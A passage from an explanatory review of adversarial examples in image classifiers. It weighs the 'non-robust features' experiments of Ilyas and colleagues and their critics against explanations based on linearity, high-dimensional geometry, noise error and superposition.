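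| Training method and pictures | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

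The third network was trained without any attacks, yet it resisted many of them. The fourth was trained on pictures made by the same procedure and resisted almost none, so the procedure alone doesn't create robustness. The weakness therefore depends partly on the training data, not just on the network's design or the training method. But the third network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one whose features it was meant to learn.

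Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated this experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. They measured about 19% accuracy at the budget of 0.5, close to the original result. When each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, which allows a larger total change, accuracy was 12.4%, and it fell to 4.3% when they left out the usual random flipping and cropping of training pictures. They conclude that filtering the data isn't enough to make a network robust, and that some of the weakness comes from the network.

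### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests the odd prediction directly. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Change the picture, within a budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the changed picture with the target class as its label, and discard the correct label.
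5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks badly mislabeled. In one version, the researchers chose the target labels at random, so one cat might be labeled "ship" and the next "frog". In the other, they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog "frog".

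They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

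Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Scores on Restricted ImageNet are harder to compare with guessing, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in that dataset are breeds or types of dog.

The lower scores, from the fixed labels, are stronger evidence. When the labels are random, a picture's visible content is almost unrelated to its label, but under the fixed rule it consistently points to the wrong class. For example, the rule relabelled pictures of cats as deer, so a network that learned to recognise "deer" by their visible shape would label every cat in the test set a deer and score close to 0%. A network that labels cats correctly must have learned to recognise them from the noise added to pictures of birds, which the rule had relabelled as cats.

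Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the network gave the label that the visible shapes would suggest, which was the one after the correct label on the list. On CIFAR-10 it gave that label 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time. It had therefore learned more from the invisible patterns than from the visible ones, even though both predicted the labels during training.

A control experiment rules out the possibility that the procedure reveals the correct labels. The researchers rebuilt the fixed-label set, but computed the noise against an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answers, so the noise contained few features of the target class. A new network trained on this set mostly learned the wrong labels, such as "deer" for cats. It gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the next label on the list 65.5% of the time.

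The patterns were also predictive on CIFAR-10.1, a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set that other researchers assembled later. The network trained with random labels scored 55% on it, and the one trained with fixed labels scored 44%.

The same idea could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If both have learned the same fragile patterns, reversing those patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from this set, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of that design. Five designs are a small sample, but the theory predicts this relation, which we would not expect if adversarial examples were random accidents.

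These results do much to justify the weakest step in the argument from the panda, from "this can change the answer" to "the answer normally rests on this". They show that the patterns the noise acts on can produce correct answers on pictures with no noise in them. But they don't show how much an ordinary network relies on those patterns. An ordinary network learns from pictures in which visible and invisible patterns agree, so it could rely on either, and the 43.7% figure doesn't measure how much it relies on each.

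### Explanations that are faithful or meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on invisible patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation has to include those patterns, which people will find meaningless. An explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers makes sense to people but omits some of what the network used.

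Some methods make explanations look tidier by building in assumptions about what a good explanation looks like, and this may hide the patterns that the network depends on. According to Ilyas and colleagues, getting intelligible explanations requires training the network to use features that people also use. Adversarial training is one way to do this, and the gradients of networks trained with it tend to look more meaningful to people.

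How much this matters depends on how many of the classifier's answers the invisible patterns decide. If they decide one in a hundred, an explanation in terms of ears and whiskers is nearly complete. The claim also depends on the assumption that people can't understand a pattern they can't see. People can't see some of the colours in a bird's plumage, but a biologist with the right camera can describe them and say what they are for. Researchers might similarly describe an invisible pattern in a photograph, perhaps by how it arises or how fine its detail is. The experiments count against explanations that are presented as complete but include only things people can see in the picture, though they don't show that every other kind of explanation must fail.

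### Leaks, copies and quirks

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rebuilt the mislabelled training sets and obtained the same effect. Both had been sceptical at first. No commentator reported a failed replication, so the discussion was about what the result means.

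One worry was that the noise might contain faint traces of visible features. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the noise can move it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. With random labels, the pictures labelled "cat" are half cats at +1.1 and half dogs at −0.9, so they average +0.1. Those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could use this small difference to learn to tell cats from dogs by the visible feature.

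Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten features that he could prove were robust. A linear classifier trained on only these features, using the random-label version of CIFAR-10, reached 23.5% on ordinary test pictures. Visible features could thus account for a good part of the 63.3%, and more complex robust features might account for more. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet score.)

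On the fixed-label version, the same method scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the visible features mislead. All the cats are now labelled "deer", and noise that moves a feature by 0.1 doesn't stop them looking like cats. Goh found no leakage there and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the 43.7%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-label set partly to deal with leakage.

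Alternatively, the new network may have been copying the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. The wrong labels were another network's mistakes, which carry information. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass a frog, and a new network trained on that error will learn the same association. Wallace regards the experiment with noise as a special case of learning from errors.

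Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but don't consider it an objection, because the new network can do well on ordinary pictures only if what it copies is useful there. Green backgrounds, for example, do help to identify frogs. Their answer is sound but incomplete, since it doesn't settle what the two networks have in common. A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features partly overlap.

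Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial noise carries no useful pattern. He altered each picture so that one network would give the wrong answer while ten others of the same design kept giving the right one. This discourages changes that resemble the target class, because they would mislead the other ten as well. The attack still fooled the chosen network 99.3% of the time. A freshly trained network gave the intended wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a standard attack with the same limit on how much it could alter each picture.

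Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of noise.

| Noise in the training pictures | Correct label on ordinary test pictures | Next label on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, total change up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, total change up to 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard attack, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

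With his noise, the new network learned the false labels from the visible shapes. This result counts against the simplest version of the copying theory, because the labels in his set also matched the attacked network's answers, but the new network didn't recover that network's way of classifying.

With the standard attacks, the new network still learned something about the correct labels, but less than in the original experiment. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the visible shapes influenced the network more than the invisible patterns did. Which of the two has more influence therefore depends on the attack and on how large a change it is allowed to make.

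Nakkiran also built a case where the data contain no fragile pattern. The pictures are entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a network was trained until it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 pictures, including those with wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training pictures. The weakness came from forcing it to fit the wrong labels.

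Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that networks are vulnerable at least partly because they rely on features that help on ordinary pictures. If the vulnerability came only from sensitivity to unhelpful features, better training might remove it, but they argue that repairing such accidental faults won't be enough. They add that Nakkiran's noise doesn't fool other networks, and that those networks learn nothing from it, which fits their account of why attacks transfer.

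The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* makes a broader claim, but the narrower one survives Nakkiran's experiments. Nakkiran himself holds that standard attacks find features and that bugs are also abundant. The 2026 measurements by Crawford and colleagues fit this division: accidental quirks explained many of the successful attacks with small budgets and almost none at 8/255. Nakkiran did find quirks at 8/255 when he searched for them, which suggests that the kind of weakness an attacker finds depends on the method.

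The definition of a non-robust feature has held up less well under criticism than the experiments. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part doesn't help predict the label. Nakkiran considers the definition empty because, under it, every collection of pictures has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept Goh's point but answer that the fixed-label experiment rules out such mixtures. The noise would reverse only the useless part of a mixture, so a new network would connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures, but the network did not fail. The evidence for invisible useful patterns therefore rests on that experiment rather than on the definition.

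### Other ways of learning from pictures

All these networks learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues point out that even a meaningless mark can predict a label if somebody adds it to every picture of one class. They argue that a real feature should also be useful to a network that learns in some other way.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal values and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

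They used two sets of rebuilt training pictures, one made with a robust network and one with an ordinary network, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. For each training method T, they divided the accuracy U reached with the rebuilt pictures by the accuracy reached with the originals. The cross-paradigm relative usefulness is the lowest of the four ratios:

$$\min_{T}\;\frac{U(\text{rebuilt pictures},\,T)}{U(\text{original pictures},\,T)}$$

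On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust features kept 64.5% of the original accuracy when the network learned from labels, but only 14.1% in a diffusion model. The robust features kept 88.0% with labels and 86.1% in the diffusion model.

Attacks showed a similar pattern. Adversarial examples made for one network trained on labels also fooled networks of other designs trained the same way. They rarely fooled networks trained by another method, even when the design was the same. Noise patterns derived from a contrastive network, which is trained without labels, gave an accuracy of 60.0% under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under training on labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to a particular way of training.

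The comparison is fair in that both sets of pictures came from networks trained on labels, yet only the robust features carried over well. But it doesn't test whether a pattern predicts the label. A network that fills in missing parts of a picture gains almost nothing from a pattern that changes each pixel by a step or two, however well the pattern separates cats from dogs. The low ratios show that the invisible patterns are a minor part of what there is to learn about a picture. They don't contradict the fixed-label experiment's evidence that the patterns predict labels.

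The result does weaken the idea that preferring ears to invisible patterns is only human prejudice. Visible features help with many tasks, which is one good reason to prefer them that doesn't depend on human eyesight.

### Fragments of visible features or artifacts

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of the invisible patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network could respond to a tiny trace of whiskers that means nothing to people on its own. The visible and invisible features would then be entangled, and adversarial noise would work by altering fragments of meaningful patterns.

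To test this, they trained networks on the mislabelled sets, so that the networks would learn mainly invisible patterns. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt with robust networks, where only visible features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the tested networks should do no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23% on these pictures, depending on how robust the filtering network was, though leakage could explain some of that. The network trained with fixed labels scored between 11% and 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. But on a small-scale version of the nine ImageNet classes, the fixed-label network scored between 22% and 24%, about twice the 11% chance rate. The fixed-label scores probably understate the entanglement, because training with fixed labels makes the network misread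 visible features, but the case still rests mostly on the ImageNet pictures.

Springer and colleagues also found the effect, but with lower scores than Ilyas and colleagues on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. They obtained 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with fixed ones. The fixed-label score is about half the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, so the size of the effect varies between experiments.

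If the patterns are fragments of whiskers, an explanation that mentions whiskers may be more accurate than Ilyas and colleagues allow. The network would be using the right part of the animal in an unfamiliar way. That would make it harder to argue that the network relies on the wrong features, though the network would be no safer from attack.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner asks whether the invisible features are proper objects of scientific study or products of the way deep networks process their input. They could be artifacts in Buckner's sense, useful for prediction but partly a product of the processing. The question matters most where people use networks to make discoveries. Buckner mentions the search for exoplanets and the prediction of protein folds, where a pattern that no human had noticed might be a finding or a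 mistake.

The relabelled pictures can't show whether the patterns are real properties of cats or artifacts that reliably accompany them, because either would pass the test. The scores on CIFAR-10.1 show that the patterns extend beyond the original test set, but artifacts would too if the new pictures went through similar cameras and software. The pneumonia networks likewise did well on new X-rays as long as they came from the same hospitals. A better test would be to photograph the same kinds of object with different equipment, process the pictures differently, and check whether a network trained only on the invisible patterns could still recognise the objects.

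## The case that sensitivity to noise is a by-product of high dimension

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the effect of adversarial noise to the evidence it contains, but other researchers attribute it to the large number of quantities that a classifier combines. Small changes to each quantity add up to a large change in the answer if they all push the same way. The imperfections of an ordinary photograph don't line up like this, so a label that flips under attack may reveal little about what the classifier relies on when it isn't under attack.

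### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who adds η_i to pixel value i changes the total by w_i η_i. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every value the full distance, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues give the resulting shift as

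$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\eta_i=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each value changes by 0.007, as in the panda example, the weighted total shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In logistic regression, this total is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, so a shift of 10.5 against the correct label divides its odds by about 36,000. A classifier that was 99.9% confident in that label would then give it a probability of less than 3%.

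Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 0.007 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.03. The attacker's pattern is √n times as effective, which is 388 times here.

A firm's accounts work the same way. If a clerk records each of 150,000 payments a penny too high or too low at random, the total is typically wrong by about £4. If he records every payment a penny too low, the total is wrong by £1,500.

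But a large number of inputs doesn't by itself make a classifier sensitive to faint noise. The classifier that tells cows from camels by average greenness resists such noise because it gives each of its 50,176 numbers a weight of only 1/50,176, so the product mn is 1. The formula gives a large shift when a classifier has many sizeable weights, some positive and some negative, whose effects largely cancel on ordinary pictures because neighbouring pixels are similar. A successful attack therefore shows that the classifier depends on fine differences between pixel values, but not whether those differences are good evidence for the label.

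### From a weighted sum to a deep network

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to a given picture one can approximate its loss by a straight-line rule:

$$L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\eta_i$$

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss for pixel value i. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the most damaging pattern:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

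This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda's noise. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. For example, a common part called a ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero.

They tried the method on several kinds of classifier, with pixel values between 0 and 1 for the digits.

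| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (one weighted sum per label) | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (a deep network of nearly linear parts) | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

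A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. Unlike the others, the RBF network gives a confident answer only when a picture is close to a stored template. It also made many mistakes on the altered digits, but with hardly any confidence, whereas its confidence on ordinary test digits was 60.6%. Such networks generalise poorly, so they are not a practical replacement.

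The linear explanation also accounts for how adversarial pictures are distributed and why those made for one network fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily further in the attack direction and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Adversarial pictures therefore form broad regions, and are not scattered among ordinary ones like rational numbers among the reals, as Szegedy and colleagues had guessed. Networks that learn similar weights will share much of these regions, which would explain why the same pictures fool them. When a maxout network and a softmax regression both mislabelled an adversarial digit made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

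Adding random noise to the training pictures barely helped, as expected from the factor of √n. A maxout network trained with random changes of 0.25 to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 17.9% for one trained on adversarial digits.

### Threes and sevens

The clearest test used logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This model has no hidden layers and one weight for each of the 784 pixels, so anyone can print its weights as a picture. The fast gradient sign method is exact here because the model is a weighted sum. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed by the method at ε = 0.25.

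So a model doesn't have to be deep or complex to have this weakness, and it isn't safe just because people can read every step of its calculation. Reading the steps may not make its reasons clear either. When Goodfellow and colleagues printed the signs of the weights, which are the worst-case pattern, the result didn't look related to 3s and 7s.

The digit model also shows the flaw in the argument from the panda. The model classifies using only a weighted sum, so the weights that the attacker uses against it are the same ones that make it right on 98.4% of ordinary digits. The argument is right that the model depends on the same thing in both cases, but wrong that this thing is irrelevant. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the weighted sum is a useful feature that a small change can reverse. The linear explanation is compatible with theirs because it shows arithmetically how a useful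 feature can be fragile.

Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless doubted that such models understand their tasks, and they had better evidence than the flipped labels alone. When they showed a maxout network 10,000 pictures of random static, it gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The network is therefore badly overconfident about unfamiliar pictures, which is a reason not to trust it with them. But this doesn't show that it uses irrelevant cues when it reads a real digit.

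### Whether networks are straight enough

The derivation for deep networks depends on the straight-line approximation, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network made of ReLUs and similar parts is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its slope changes at their borders. Their algorithm finds every border on the line between two pictures. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an ordinary picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region.

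They found many region borders between the starting picture and the adversarial one. In one set of tests, the line towards the adversarial picture crossed more regions per unit of distance than a line in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the difference was common but not universal. The slope also changed along the way, with gradients differing from the one at the starting picture by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

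They are right that a strictly linear model describes deep networks poorly, even close to a picture. But a one-step attack can succeed even if the gradient changes a lot, as long as most of the small contributions still push the same way on average. In thousands of dimensions, a gradient can gain large components in unrelated directions, which increases the measured error of the linear approximation without cancelling the attack. The logistic regression result doesn't depend on that approximation, so linearity is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

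Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along the same distance, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This is consistent with the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the shift εmn depends on the size of the slopes. A network can resist attacks by being both linear and nearly flat around each picture.

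### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Another version of the argument starts from the error rate and needs no assumption about weights or slopes. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, sets up a problem with a known correct rule. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to determine which sphere the point is on.

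A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the correct answer couldn't change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from starting points on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

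Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. Suppose a classifier's errors cover 1% of the inner sphere and form a round cap at one pole, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points on average. If the equator is at height 0 and the pole is at height 1, the cap begins at 0.98 in three dimensions and at about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. A typical point in 500 dimensions is near the equator, so it has to move only about 0.10 to reach an error.

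Gilmer and colleagues prove that for any classifier, the average distance d(E) to the set of errors E is limited by

$$d(E)\le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, which must be at least 50%. Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations, for example 2.33 for 99%. The O means the limit holds up to a constant factor. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and their errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

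On these spheres, then, a classifier that makes even a few errors will have nearby errors. These don't show that it uses irrelevant features, because a classifier that follows the correct rule with rare mistakes would have them too.

The same study also gives some support to the opposing view. The correct rule is to add up the squares of all the coordinates. The researchers trained a simpler network that multiplies each square by a weight before adding, then compares the total with 1. It is right everywhere only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of its 500 weights were outside this range. It still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, because the weights that were too large offset those that were too small, but an attack could find errors. With 50 million training points, the same design learned a correct set of weights and had no adversarial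 examples.

In this case, adversarial examples exposed a faulty rule that a huge test had missed. The network relied slightly too much or too little on some coordinates, but all of them were relevant to the answer, unlike the grass that a flawed cow detector relies on.

### How far the geometry applies to pictures

The theorem assumes that the data spread out equally in every direction, but pictures don't. Handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Gilmer and colleagues imagined a classifier whose errors all lie far out in the direction in which MNIST digits vary most. It would mislabel 1% of the digits, and the average distance to an error would be 6.59. A real network they trained mislabelled 0.7%, but the average distance was only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits would allow a network to be about five times as robust without being more accurate.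 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Errors may also lie in different places on different tasks. On the spheres, attacks succeeded using only legitimate data points. But Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a highly non-linear artificial visual task, and adversarial errors fell by 90% when they allowed only altered pictures that the task itself could have produced. The remaining errors tended to be close to the true border between the classes and resembled cases that people also find hard.

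In that task, most adversarial errors involved pictures that the classifier would never be given in ordinary use, as one would expect if the errors reveal little about how it handles ordinary pictures. It is harder to check whether the same is true of photographs, because nobody can say exactly which arrangements of pixels could be a photograph.

### Errors in ordinary noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the geometry to real pictures without assuming anything about how pictures are distributed. They take one correctly labelled picture and add random noise, drawn from a bell curve with spread σ, to every pixel value. As expected, classifiers mislabel some of these noisy copies. They ask how close to the clean picture the nearest error should be, given these errors.

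Suppose the border between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from the clean picture. A noisy copy is wrong if the noise carries it across, and only the part of the noise that points straight at the border matters. That part follows a bell curve with spread σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies is wrong, then

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in this formula, but the total size of the noise depends on it and is about σ√n, because every direction contributes. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the border is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the noisy copies are about 5.54 away, 24 times as far. An attacker can skip the noise in irrelevant directions and move straight to the border.

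The border of a real network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors they could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most test pictures, the distance to the error was close to the prediction. In one example, again a panda, noise moved the picture a distance of 31.4, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From this, the formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found a much closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024.

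A theorem about Gaussian noise guarantees that half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. For the clean image, the relation between error rate and distance has been observed but doesn't always hold. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks but did no better in random noise, because its decision boundaries were far from flat.

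If the regularity holds, the panda's change of label is no more mysterious than an occasional mistake on a very grainy photograph. A classifier that used only ears and fur would have adversarial examples too, unless it made almost no errors in heavy noise, which is hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with noise of spread 0.15, it correctly labelled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of new noisy ones.

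However, the argument doesn't explain why the classifier makes mistakes when noise is added. The classifier may rely on fragile patterns that the noise drowns out, in which case its features would be part of the explanation. The geometry makes a flipped label weaker evidence that the features are wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

### Features that share space

The last version of the argument moves from pixel values to the features inside a network. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, tells 1,000 ImageNet classes apart using a final layer of only 512 numbers. Such a layer can keep at most 512 features completely separate, but it can store more if they partly overlap, which is called superposition.

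One way to describe this is to give each feature i a direction v_i of length 1 in the space of the layer's values. The layer's state h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength a_i with which the feature is present. To read off feature j, later parts of the network measure how far h points in direction v_j:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the correct reading. The sum is interference from other features, to the extent that they overlap with j. An ordinary picture contains only a few of the features, so the interference is small and the network can learn to ignore it.

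Suppose the "gibbon" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If three of these are present at full strength, they cause a false gibbon reading of 0.3, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.4. But an attacker who adds each of the 50 at a strength of 0.2 produces a false reading of 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as strong as a real gibbon. This is the same arithmetic as εmn, with features in place of pixels. In a deep network, the attacker can exploit the overlaps again at every layer.

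On this account, the "gibbon" feature may respond to the right things in ordinary photographs, and the attack makes the network detect a gibbon where there is none. The flipped label is then evidence of how the network stores its features, but we can infer little from it about whether the network learned good ones. A network could store background cues such as "grass" and "sand" in the same way, so superposition doesn't show that the features are right either.

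Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They extended a 2022 toy model by Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. If all 100 share the space evenly, the typical overlap between two features is about 0.2. The model has no pictures or labels, so an attack is the small change to the input that most spoils the reconstruction.

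A network of this kind stores more features when each one is present less often, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition. They trained 30 networks, and those with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped, however, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the amount of superposition.

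The evidence from real images is less direct, because nobody can count the true features in a network trained on them. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few items in a long list of learned features. It rebuilt the values of the robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong, many-step attack increased the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack increased it only to 128.

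Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change the superposition in ResNet18 to test the effect on its robustness. Without that experiment, the autoencoder results fit their theory but don't show how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes. Adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and the change that makes its activations easier to reconstruct could be different from the one that makes it robust.

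### Enough to cause the weakness, but not the only cause

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on classification. In their artificial task, each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the most. They could therefore recalculate the correct label after each attack and distinguish mistakes by the classifier from attacks that had changed the correct label.

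When the network had to compress its classes into a third as many dimensions, the attacks closely followed the overlaps between the classes. The researchers calculated the best attack from these overlaps and compared its direction with that of the attack a standard search found. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, they found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, whatever limit they set on the size of the change. Any change big enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct label.

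This second result refines the linear explanation. The uncompressed network also computed only weighted sums, but its weights matched the correct rule, so an attacker had no mismatch to exploit.

The overlaps also explain when attacks transfer. When the features in the training data occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and an attack made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When features occurred together in a strong pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

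The researchers then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, and narrowed the last layer to different widths. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with the strongest correlation labelled only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten dimensions.

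Superposition in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the better network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability. The linear digit model, for example, is vulnerable for a different reason, since it has only two labels and one weighted sum, and so doesn't have many learned features to compress.

Superposition may also be a consequence of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to fit into the same space. To test this, Elimadi gave the toy network 30 strong features (amplitude 6.0) and 70 faint ones (amplitude 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary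 network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

However, the experiment nearly guarantees this outcome. The attacker could change each input by a tenth of its average size, which is about 1.3 when each feature is present a fifth of the time. That is more than six times the largest value a faint feature can take. The attacker could therefore completely overwrite any faint feature, so keeping these features would do little to help a network trained under attack. The task also has no labels for the features to predict, so they are "non-robust" only in the sense of being faint.

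If the proposal holds for real classifiers, superposition and non-robust features are part of the same explanation. A network would learn many faint but useful patterns and run out of room to represent them separately, and both the patterns and their overlaps would make it vulnerable. This would also fit the finding that networks can learn correct labels from the noise in relabelled pictures, which the sphere and random-noise arguments don't explain. The faint patterns would then also contribute to ordinary answers, and whether they are the wrong features would again depend on whether they remain useful outside the collection the network learned from.

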